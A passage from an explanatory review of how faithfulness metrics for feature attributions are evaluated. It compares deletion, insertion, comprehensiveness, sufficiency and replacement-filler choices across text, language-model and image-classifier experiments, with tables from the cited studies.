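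They also give an average-case result for the curves $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time if the mean $n$-th power of the reference inputs is between $\frac{1}{2}$ and 1. That condition isn't quite sufficient, because the rate also depends heavily on the mean of the reference inputs themselves. If that mean is zero, the stated range holds, but with $n = 2$ and a single reference input of 0.75, the signs differ only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

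They suggest defining the question and then querying the model directly. One such question is whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. They calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90 per cent of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too steeply.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. This is consistent with the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' test, because a gradient can be accurate at one point without constraining the function elsewhere.

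*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here appears to mean that the ranking puts even closely correlated features in order. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between models. This conflict would remain even if everyone agreed on a baseline.

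### How large is the bias in a deep network?

None of these derivations shows how large the bias is in a deep network. The scores of 7 and 10 in the linear example depend on the chosen input and weights. With a different input or different weights, the two rankings could coincide and the gap would be zero. In the classifier that adds up embeddings, the gap from changing the filler is always zero. Liu and colleagues' derivation shows which metric resembles which method, but not how much that resemblance affects the method's score.

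A formula for the size would have to include the network's output on the altered inputs. In a linear model, removing "superb" has the same effect in a complete review as in one made mostly of mask tokens. In a deep network, the two effects may differ considerably, particularly if the network was not trained on heavily masked text. Picard and colleagues similarly argue that the effect of a replacement in an image is hard to predict as it passes through a network's layers, which makes the coupling between methods and baselines much harder to study than in the linear case. They measure the coupling experimentally instead.

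## Text-classifier experiments that change the metric

Liu and colleagues tested their derivation on trained networks by scoring six attribution methods on three metrics, and methods did tend to score best on their own metric. Other researchers have since found similar results with other approaches, but they disagree about whether to keep using these metrics.

### Six methods on three metrics

Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer on top, and BERT on each of three English datasets. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, and BERT is a language model built from many attention layers. The classifiers sorted film reviews (SST2) and Yelp reviews into positive and negative, and AG News articles into world news and business news. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 for the LSTM on SST2 to 0.96 for BERT on Yelp. The texts averaged 19 to 41 words,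 and each result is an average over 300 random test texts.

| What the metric does before measuring the fall in confidence | Methods with the same definition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts all embeddings slightly | Gradient, SmoothGrad, iterative gradient | These three did best, with iterative gradient first |
| Sets the top words' embeddings to zero | Gradient times input, IG | These two tended to do best, with IG ahead |
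| Blocks the top attention weights | Ranked attention weights | Ranked attention did best and the rest were close together |

Within each group, the more precise approximation usually scored better. IG improved as it used more points along its path, and it improved more on BERT than on the LSTM, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that BERT's output changes less smoothly. SmoothGrad scored only slightly better than the plain gradient, and their curves nearly coincide.

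More precise methods no longer scored consistently better when their definition of importance did not match the metric. For example, IG is a finer version of gradient times input, but it did not consistently beat gradient times input on the small-shift metric. Liu and colleagues describe the order among mismatched methods as relatively random.

They warn that this can make comparisons between methods misleading. Suppose someone refines SmoothGrad and reports that the new version beats IG on the small-shift metric. IG would probably have lost to the old version too, so the result is weak evidence that the refinement helped. They advise fixing a definition of importance first, then choosing the method, the metric and the comparison methods to fit it.

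The same warning applies to the earlier practice of judging attention by its agreement with gradients. Critics of attention had also proposed a second test, that altering a faithful explanation should alter the prediction. Liu and colleagues reply with a toy function for which a tiny change in the input leaves the output the same but greatly changes the gradient's direction. The gradient is correct at both points, so the instability comes from the function, and it would be rash to blame the explanation.

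### How much of the match is built in?

The match between method and metric almost guaranteed some of these results. The iterative gradient method optimises what the small-shift metric measures, so its first place mainly shows that the optimiser works. Ranked attention has a similar advantage because the method and the metric both pick out the largest attention weights.

The erasure result is more informative because gradient times input and IG only estimate the effect of setting a word's embedding to zero, and in a deep network those estimates could have been too poor to help. But IG also uses the zero embedding as its baseline, the same vector the metric uses to replace words. IG's advantage might come from the shared definition or from the shared zero vector, and Liu and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two because it never varies the replacement vector.

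The small-shift metric needs a direction for every embedding, but gradient times input gives one number per word. The paper does not describe how it converts that number into a shift, and a poor conversion would lower the method's score regardless of how faithful its attributions are.

Finally, the scores appear only as curves, with no table of values. The curves support the claim that matched methods tend to score higher, but they don't show exactly how large the advantage is or how often a mismatched method might overcome it.

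The survey by Sarpong and Commey includes a cruder case of a built-in match, in which some researchers use completeness itself as a measure of faithfulness. IG passes this test trivially, while the plain gradient is penalized for lacking a property it was not designed to satisfy.

### Do all definitions have equal status?

Liu and colleagues go further and claim that explanations from different definitions have "equal status", so a difference between two explanations is not by itself a reason to reject either.

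A classifier may react strongly to a tiny change in the embedding of "film" and yet lose no confidence when that embedding becomes zero. A gradient would measure the first fact about the classifier and an erasure method the second, and it is hard to see what would make either one the true importance of "film". Liu and colleagues accept that this makes the choice of metric rather subjective and dependent on the application and the audience.

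A matching definition is very easy to construct. Zhou and Shah pointed out that any method comes first on a metric that measures closeness to its own output. This is true even of a fixed list of random numbers, which nobody would treat as equal to IG. An explanation needs more than a matching definition to be worth having.

Users who ask which words a classifier relied on are also asking a more specific question than the claim allows. In an LSTM with attention, the vector at the position of "film" already carries information from neighbouring words, so a large attention weight there does not show that the model relied on "film". Ranked attention could therefore score perfectly on the attention-blocking metric and still be a poor guide to which words the model relied on. Tests with planted shortcuts, where researchers know which words matter, can expose this failure whatever definition the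 method started from.

The claim seems right as an objection to using gradients to judge attention, but it does not follow that all definitions are equally good for answering a particular question.

### Searching for the best ranking

The issue is at its sharpest with the beam search of Zhou and Shah, which beat all five existing methods on comprehensiveness. It beat them on sufficiency too, and took no longer than LIME, the best of the five. (The classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.)

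| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 4.75 |
| Search keeping 1 partial ranking | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| Search keeping 100 partial rankings | 0.740 | 0.020 | 4.37 |

Even the simplest version, which picks the best next word at each step without revising earlier choices, beats LIME on both scores in less than a tenth of the time.

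A metric scores a ranking of features, so searching for the highest-scoring ranking is itself an attribution method. This is a problem for anyone who defends a new method by its high comprehensiveness score. If comprehensiveness is what makes an explanation faithful, the search gives more faithful explanations than LIME, and faster. If LIME's explanation still seems preferable, faithfulness must involve something that comprehensiveness doesn't measure, and comprehensiveness scores can't settle which method is more faithful. Zhou and Shah accept comprehensiveness as the standard and recommend the search to practitioners.

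Optimising a metric can make it a worse measure (Goodhart's law), so Zhou and Shah scored the search on metrics it had not optimised. Deleting the word it ranked highest flipped the prediction for 25.0 per cent of texts, about the same as LIME's 25.5. Deleting words in its ranked order flipped the prediction after 25.2 per cent of the words on average, slightly better than LIME's 28.1. Its scores correlated less well than LIME's with the effects of deleting individual words (0.438 against 0.527). When Zhou and Shah shuffled the rankings with random noise, the search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but remained the highest.

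These checks are evidence against overfitting to one formula, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness because they all delete words in the same way and use the same classifier. If the classifier behaves oddly on texts with missing words, all the metrics share the error. The search also returns only an order, so it doesn't show whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

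### Telling an explanation from noise

When metrics disagree, some may be better than others. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins by using four methods to explain one classifier's prediction for the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first on the share of words one must delete to flip the prediction, but last on sufficiency. Occlusion's rankings were the reverse.

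To decide which metric to trust, they define the *diagnosticity* of a metric $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ scores explanation $u$ above explanation $v$, given that $u$ really is more faithful. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they made $v$ a list of random numbers and drew $u$ from LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of the gradient and IG. They built 8,000 such pairs for every combination of a dataset (SST, IMDB film reviews, AG News) and a classifier (BERT and a convolutional network, or CNN). The table gives averages over the three datasets, with the number of times one must run the classifier to score one explanation.

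| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether deleting the top word flips the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Share of words deleted before the prediction flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Correlation with the effects of single deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity (whether confidence rises as more important words arrive) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
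| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should always adopt comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a 2026 study of how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations, cites their paper as the reason for scoring LIME and KernelSHAP with these two metrics.

The score of 8 per cent is far below the 50 per cent a coin toss would get, mostly because of ties. Deleting one word seldom flips a prediction, so the real explanation and the random one usually both score zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found the same effect in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, which extends diagnosticity to explanations that language models write in prose. One of their metrics rose from 0.030 to 0.752 on a fact-checking task when they replaced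 its yes-or-no score with a continuous one.

At the top of the table, sufficiency leads monotonicity by about 0.3 percentage points on both classifiers, roughly the sampling error expected from 8,000 pairs per dataset. The recommendation of sufficiency over monotonicity therefore depends on sufficiency being faster.

A larger problem is the assumption that real methods beat random numbers. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$, but they do not measure $\varepsilon$. Suppose a third of the real explanations were no better than noise. A metric that did no better than chance on these but judged all the other pairs correctly would score only $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 83$ per cent. Scores around 75 per cent might therefore reflect weak metrics, weak explanations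 or both.

The limitation of diagnosticity that matters most for bias is that it never tests a metric on two real methods. Liu and colleagues' three metrics might all easily separate gradients from noise and still each rank a different method first. Zaman and Srivastava set a harder test in this respect. They edited a language model's knowledge in two ways, so that both versions gave the same answer for different reasons, and checked whether a metric scored a version's own reason above the other version's. None of the metrics they tested beat chance on every task and model. Those metrics are for written explanations, so the result does not transfer directly to feature attribution, but it suggests that telling an explanation from random numbers is an easy test.

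### Three errors in evaluation

Ju, Zhang and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021). They describe three errors in how researchers evaluate attributions and give an experiment for each.

The first error is to treat human annotations as the correct explanation. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a set of four-option reading-comprehension questions, and replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time. It often didn't need the question as a person would, so a faithful explanation of its answers would have looked wrong to a human annotator.

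The second error is to use one attribution method as the standard for judging another, and Ju and colleagues argue that deletion metrics do this. If AOPC deletes only one word, it measures the same quantity as occlusion. They tested three methods with a BERT classifier on SST-2. Occlusion deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that BERT considers likely in that position and averages the results. HEDGE keeps a span of words, replaces everything else with padding tokens, and measures how far the prediction lies from the decision boundary. All the metrics altered 20 per cent of the words except the last, which they designed to resemble HEDGE. That metric pads the words that a method ranks as unimportant.

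| Method | AOPC, deletion (higher is better) | Deletion score, deletion (lower is better) | AOPC, BERT's words (higher is better) | Deletion score, BERT's words (lower is better) | AOPC, padding unimportant words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** |

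Occlusion ranks first whenever the metric deletes words, and Marg ranks first whenever the metric replaces them with BERT's suggestions. Switching between AOPC and the deletion score never changes which method ranks first, so the replacement rule determines the winner. Ju and colleagues conclude that one can make any of the three methods rank first, and that nobody should use such metrics to compare methods.

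The evidence for "any of the three" is uneven, though. HEDGE came last on all four ordinary metrics. It won only when Ju and colleagues changed both the filler and which words the metric alters. A reader who finds that test unreasonable can still learn from the table that HEDGE does badly when a metric removes the words it ranks highest, and that occlusion and Marg are too close for the metrics to separate.

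The third error concerns stability. Researchers sometimes replace a few words with synonyms, find that the attributions change while the prediction doesn't, and call the attribution method unreliable. Ju and colleagues built a two-stage classifier in which the first stage selects about 20 per cent of the words and the second sees only those, so they could observe which words the classifier used. They then searched for small synonym changes that would alter the selection. With 10 per cent of the words changed, 31.8 per cent of SST-2 texts had a version with the same prediction but no selected words in common with the original. A faithful attribution should therefore sometimes change even when the prediction doesn't, much as in Liu and colleagues' toy function. Because the search looked for the worst cases, it does not show how often ordinary rewording has this effect.

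### The dispute over comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Ju and colleagues and Zhou and Shah start from nearly the same observation, that a deletion metric is an attribution method in another form. Ju and colleagues conclude that comparisons on such metrics measure only similarity between methods, while Zhou and Shah see a reason to use the metric as the method. Chan and colleagues treat comprehensiveness as an imperfect measure of a faithfulness that exists independently of it, so they can ask how often it is correct.

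The papers disagree less in their data than in their advice. Chan and colleagues found that a metric can distinguish real explanations from noise three times in four, but whether occlusion or Marg ranks first can still depend on the metric's replacement rule. The first finding supports using comprehensiveness to detect nearly worthless explanations, but not using a small difference in scores to choose between two good ones.

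In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test texts. They exploited the difference between complete texts and the fragments used for scoring, which are either the selected words alone or the text without them. A model can treat these fragments differently without changing how it handles anything a user would type. This does not contradict Zhou and Shah, who kept the model fixed and varied the explanation, but it is hard to equate comprehensiveness with faithfulness if the score can rise while the explanations and the behaviour they explain stay the same.

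### Metrics on current language models

The classifiers in these experiments are small and old. Recent work on large language models often studies context attribution, which scores the passages in a prompt by how much they contributed to the model's answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four such methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models. Their results are the closest modern counterpart to Liu and colleagues' experiment, and they come with numbers. These are for Qwen 3 8B:

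| Method | How it scores a passage | Predicting the effects of removals | Fall in log-probability without the top passage | Effect of the top passage on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Linear model fitted to random removals | **0.87** | 45.2 | 0.33 |
| AttriBoT | Approximates removing one passage at a time | 0.85 | **92.2** | 0.41 |
| TracLLM | Search guided by removal scores | 0.81 | 88.7 | **0.62** |
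| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values with retrieval | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.30 |

ContextCite leads at predicting the effects of removals, which its linear model learns to do. AttriBoT leads when the metric removes one passage. TracLLM leads in the last column, which combines how much of the accuracy gained from the whole context the top passage restores by itself with how much of that gain is lost without it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that metrics based on likelihood tend to favour methods built on the same assumptions.

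Two facts complicate this comparison. The first two metrics come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, and the accuracy metric comes from multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, so the dataset changes along with the metric. Matching the method to the metric also gave no advantage on Llama 3 8B, where ContextCite beat AttriBoT on the single-removal metric for all three of the main question-answering and news datasets. An exact method of removing one passage at a time could not have lost on that metric. AttriBoT approximates this method to save time, and the approximation error may have outweighed the advantage of matching the metric.

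Trinh and colleagues also propose a summary score that rewards a method for giving the same ranking before and after the model learns the contents of some passages. If faithfulness concerns what the model used, it is doubtful that the ranking should stay the same. A model that has learned a fact may stop relying on the passage that states it, and a faithful method should then give that passage a lower score.

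Other researchers have tried to improve the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions because the usual ones treat every removed word alike. The soft versions randomly mask words' embeddings with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. For instance, soft sufficiency keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80 per cent of samples.

Unfortunately this rewards high scores as such. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. IG kept 18 words and got 0.089. Noise beat IG because it left more of the review intact. The paper's remedy raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected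 share of words:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

It then averages the results over many values of $\pi$. After this correction, random scores have the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, as one would hope. The best-scoring method still depends on the metric. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but it doesn't have the best average sufficiency on either.

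Even the comprehensiveness result is fragile. The metric divides each change in output by the change that an all-zero input causes. For one model, this produces values as high as 2.4 on BoolQ but below 0.9 on the other four datasets. BoolQ therefore dominates that model's average, and without it Grad-ELLM would rank fourth of the nine methods. For the other model, random scores had a higher corrected comprehensiveness on SST2 than every real method (0.466, against 0.458 for the best real method). Chan and colleagues' finding that comprehensiveness usually ranks real explanations above noise may not hold for this version of the metric on language models.

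The uncorrected versions remain in use. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its new method has the highest soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency on every model and task combination it tests. Those scores alone can't show how much of the lead comes from better attributions and how much from a different average score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" but measures whether the predicted category changes, and it treats higher sufficiency as better. Its scores are closer to the flip metrics in Chan and colleagues' table than to the confidence-based metrics they recommend.

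### Can anyone justify a choice of metric?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* offers a position between "every definition is equal" and "one metric is best". It proves that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse the order that another gives to the same two explanations. A model from the previous section is enough to show this for the last two. Take

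$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$$

at $(1,1,1)$, with zero replacement. One explanation selects feature 1 and the other selects feature 3. Keeping only feature 1 costs 0.1 of the output and keeping only feature 3 costs 1, so feature 1 wins on sufficiency. Removing feature 1 costs nothing, because feature 2 does the same job, and removing feature 3 costs 0.1, so feature 3 wins on comprehensiveness.

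Neither metric is wrong, because "Feature 1 is enough for most of the output" and "the output depends on feature 3" are both true. The paper argues that neither the attribution itself nor the requirement that it be faithful determines which claim is meant. How people use the explanation can determine this. On this view, no metric is neutral, but some are better justified than others for a given purpose.

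The paper's test case is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons using Shapley values, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. The paper shows that this procedure amounts to maximising a particular faithfulness metric, then examines which parts of that metric the law supports. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, so plausibility alone is not enough. But it prescribes no single way of selecting them. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with the average for all applicants. Those averages can differ, so the two methods can give different principal reasons for the same refusal.

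## Experiments that change what replaces a deleted feature

In Ju and colleagues' tests, occlusion ranked first when the metric deleted words, and Marg ranked first when the metric replaced them with words predicted by BERT. BERT predicts different words for different gaps, so the best ranking could change this way even for a classifier that only adds up embeddings. A deep network may also respond differently to the same filler depending on the surrounding words, and the usual explanation is that it wasn't trained on texts with gaps.

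### Lost information and strange input

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data, such as a half-masked film review given to a classifier trained on complete reviews. When a metric masks "superb" and "moving", the classifier's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the classifier reacts oddly to mask tokens. Comprehensiveness measures the total drop in confidence and doesn't separate these two causes.

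Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument should be more precise. They point out that, for one trained model, the confidence clearly fell because the model responded to the changed words. Asking how it would have responded if masked texts had been familiar means asking about a different model.

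Their own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output depends heavily on things nobody wanted explained, such as the random numbers from which training started.

They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, so every attribution subtracts the model's output for that token, which the training data doesn't determine. In an invented example, the classifier gives "superb" a confidence of 0.95. If one training run leaves the mask token at 0.90, "superb" contributes 0.05. If another leaves it at 0.20, "superb" contributes 0.75, even though both classifiers could agree on every word in the dictionary.

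Here the arbitrary number is the same for every word, so it shifts all the attributions without reordering them. Comparisons between methods are less reliable on longer texts, because the network's odd output can depend on which words are missing. A method could then score well by removing words whose absence produces odd output, even if the network barely relied on them in the full text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this worry into its definition of faithfulness. Attributions count as faithful only if they predict the effects of some family of changes to the input, and only if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. This definition is very strict. However well attributions predicted an ordinary classifier's behaviour, no deletion test could establish that they were faithful, because the classifier wasn't trained on inputs with deleted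 features.

### Five replacement rules for text

Hase and colleagues measured how much different replacement rules disturb a classifier:

| Rule | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but the attention layers ignore the removed words |
| Mask token | A mask token in place of each removed word |
| Cutting out | A shorter text |
| Zero vector | All zeros in place of each removed word's embedding |
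| Averaging | Several texts with generated words in the gaps, whose outputs are then combined |

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, using ten random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every rule applied to the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule.

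The attention mask and the mask token were the two best rules. The better of them beat the third-best rule by these margins:

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | up to 1.61 points | up to 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | up to 5.48 points | up to 4.72 points |

Other gaps were larger. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens, and averaging was regularly more than 10 points below the best rule. Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on altered texts, but for models trained without them they recommend the attention mask or the mask token.

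In the experiments on metrics, Liu and colleagues' erasure metric zeroed embeddings, and their tests included BERT on film reviews, the combination on which zero vectors did badly here. Some of the drops in confidence they measured may therefore have been reactions to the zeros.

Accuracy is only a proxy for how strange a text looks to the model, and the results for the averaging rule show its limits. This rule was among the least accurate, although its filled-in texts should look more natural than texts full of mask tokens. In theory, an exact average over all the words that could have filled a gap, weighted by their probability, would even give the best possible prediction from the remaining words, provided that the classifier's own probabilities were accurate. One possible reason for the low accuracy is that generated words add evidence of their own. For example, filling the gaps in "A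 … and … film" with "dull" and "long" could turn a positive review into an ordinary negative one, which would lower accuracy without making the text strange. This is less of a concern for the other four rules, which add no new words.

The experiment also removed words at random and scored no attribution methods. It shows that some replacement rules disturb classifiers much more than others, but not that the disturbance changes which attribution method scores best. Ju and colleagues' table is evidence of such a change for text, and there is much more evidence for images.

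### Eleven replacement rules for images

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They used 11 replacement rules and 14,000 explanations. Some rules fill the removed pixels with one colour: black, a random colour, the dataset's average or median, or the image's average. Others insert random noise, shuffle pixels within a small area or across the whole image, or scramble the image's spatial frequencies.

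The deletion rankings changed so much with the replacement rule that someone could pick a rule to favour a particular method. The insertion rankings were much steadier. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, the deletion rankings were just as unreliable and the insertion rankings became slightly unstable (9 rules and 6,000 explanations).

Insertion's steadiness is odd, since the best ranking for a linear model depends on the filler in both tests. To explain it, Picard and colleagues measured the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion starts from pure filler, and about 80 per cent of its score came from out-of-distribution images. They suggest that a method does well on insertion if it quickly makes the image recognisable, which would help with any filler. Deletion starts from the real image, and about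 80 per cent of its score came from images that were still mostly in-distribution. They conclude that deletion could be reliable with a good enough filler, whereas insertion mainly reflects how the model handles out-of-distribution images.

These percentages are shares of the total area under the curve, but the methods' ranking depends only on the differences between their areas. Every deletion curve starts at the model's output for the intact image, and much of the area near the start is common to all the methods, so it can't affect their order. The differences may come mostly from later steps, when the image contains more filler. That would help explain why deletion rankings are so unstable even though the scores come largely from familiar images.

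Nor does a steady ranking have to be right. Sorting the methods alphabetically would give the same order under all 11 rules.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a filler that removes information and keeps the image in-distribution. They measure removal by how far the network's raw outputs fall as the filler spreads. The existing fillers that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution, and several don't remove information very well. A version of ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most of eight images made entirely of filler, so a patch that looks empty to people may still carry information for the network.

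Generative models can fill a deleted region with plausible content, but Picard and colleagues object that this content can restore the evidence the test removed. In their well-known example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution highlights the snow, but when the deletion test removes it, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match what is left. The classifier stays confident, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that area with snow as well, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

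The same thing can happen in text. If "superb" is deleted from "A superb and moving film" and a language model fills the gap, it will probably insert another word of praise. The classifier's confidence would then hardly change, even if the classifier had relied on "superb".

Faithfulness concerns which pixels the network used, and a network can use a patch of snow that is perfectly predictable from its surroundings. The objection to the generator therefore seems sound wherever a model relies on something spread across the input. One could argue in the generator's defense that predictable snow carried no information of its own, which is reasonable if the question is what a patch adds to the rest of the picture. Picard and colleagues also show two very different selections of pixels, one random and one structured, from which a generator reconstructs images with the same content. A deletion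 test would score both selections about equally.

Their alternative is a filler made for the particular network. Let $f_\ell$ be the network up to its next-to-last layer, $r$ the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, and $\varphi$ the phases, which determine where the patterns fall in the image. They search for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

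where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image. Ideally, the result activates none of the features that feed the last layer, so only that layer's constant terms affect the output. Fixing $r$ keeps the image roughly natural. This filler gave a better trade-off than the existing rules, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. The images for nine networks looked very different from one another, which supports the idea that no single filler is neutral for every model.

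Picard and colleagues tested this approach only on image models, and they acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. Each network also needs its own search. Even if an image made entirely of the filler activates no features, a patch of it inside a photograph might, because the patch has edges. Their two criteria describe the filler, so a good result on both doesn't show that the attribution method ranked first is the most faithful.

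### Adding insertion and deletion together

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, kept ordinary fillers and changed the score. They built 40 test set-ups by combining five fillers, two versions of ResNet50 and four ways of dividing an image into patches. They used them to rank six attribution methods, alongside a random ranking, on 100 ImageNet images. One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

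Three of the methods show how badly the rankings can disagree (best method first):

| Filler | Removing the most important patches first | Removing the least important patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from a random training image | IG, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, IG |
| Patches painted by a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, IG | IG, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients (IG) drops from first to last in the ranking when either the filler or the removal order changes, and ranks first again when both change. Across the 40 set-ups, removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23.

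Blücher and colleagues explain much of this by the score of a random ranking. Let $r$ be the average output as patches disappear in random order. A deletion score can be at most $r$ better than random, because the output cannot go below 0. An insertion score can be at most $1-r$ better, because the output cannot exceed 1. (Removing the least important patches first is insertion in reverse.) If a filler makes the confidence collapse at once, $r$ is small and deletion has little room to tell methods apart. With a gentle filler, insertion has little room. Adding the two improvements gives the *symmetric relevance gain*:

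$$\text{SRG} = (\text{insertion} - r) + (r - \text{deletion}) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}.$$

The random score cancels out, and the highest possible SRG is 1 whatever the filler. The invented film review has an insertion score of 0.91 and a deletion score of 0.55, so its SRG is 0.36.

This reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied much less across the set-ups, with a variance of 0.0005 for the SRG, compared with 0.0110 for deletion and 0.0128 for insertion.

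Picard and colleagues tested the SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement rules, and the rankings were as unstable as with deletion or insertion alone. They think Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because their fillers did not remove enough information. The number of methods may also matter, since a longer list has many more possible orders and more methods with similar scores that can swap ranks.

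The linear example with three features shows why the SRG can't remove the bias entirely. These are the sums over the three steps:

| Ranking | Insertion minus deletion, filler (0, 0, 0) | Insertion minus deletion, filler (0, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Features 2, 1, 3 | 20 − 7 = **13** | 20 − 16 = 4 |
| Features 1, 3, 2 | 17 − 10 = 7 | 23 − 13 = **10** |

The top-scoring method still changes with the filler. Subtraction cancels effects that are the same for every ranking, such as a quick drop in confidence whichever patches the filler covers, but not effects that depend on which features the filler replaces. Blücher and colleagues' claim that the SRG decouples the score from the filler is therefore too strong, though their experiment shows that the SRG removes an important source of instability.

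The two groups also disagree about what makes a good filler. Blücher and colleagues treat a high $r$ as a sign of reliability, because the network can still use what remains of the image. By this measure, the diffusion model was the best of their fillers. Picard and colleagues treat an output that stays high as a sign that the filler has failed to remove information. A network may stay confident because it handles missing input well or because the filler has restored the deleted evidence, and we can't tell which from its output alone. Hase and colleagues' accuracy test has the same ambiguity. Picard and colleagues' distance to the nearest training image is more useful here, since it doesn't depend on the network's confidence in the original class.

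### How much does a matching filler help?

Shapley values and the metric both require a filler for missing features, so one can measure how much a method gains when the two fillers match. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four fillers and scored each version with each of the same four fillers in the metric. The matching version always scored highest or within 0.002 of the highest. A mismatch usually lowered the SRG by 0.001 to 0.072.

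With a metric that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47, and the worst version with a different fill scored 0.40. LRP, the best method of another type, scored 0.35, so the mismatch did not change which type scored highest. But the gradient scored 0.25 and IG 0.23 on the same test, and an advantage of 0.07 would be more than enough to reverse the order of two methods that close together.

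The experiment also shows that the results depend heavily on the network's training. Two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but one was trained on heavily altered images. That version still recognised pictures when patches of average colour covered most of the content, while the standard version's confidence soon fell.

### Soft erasure and the reference input

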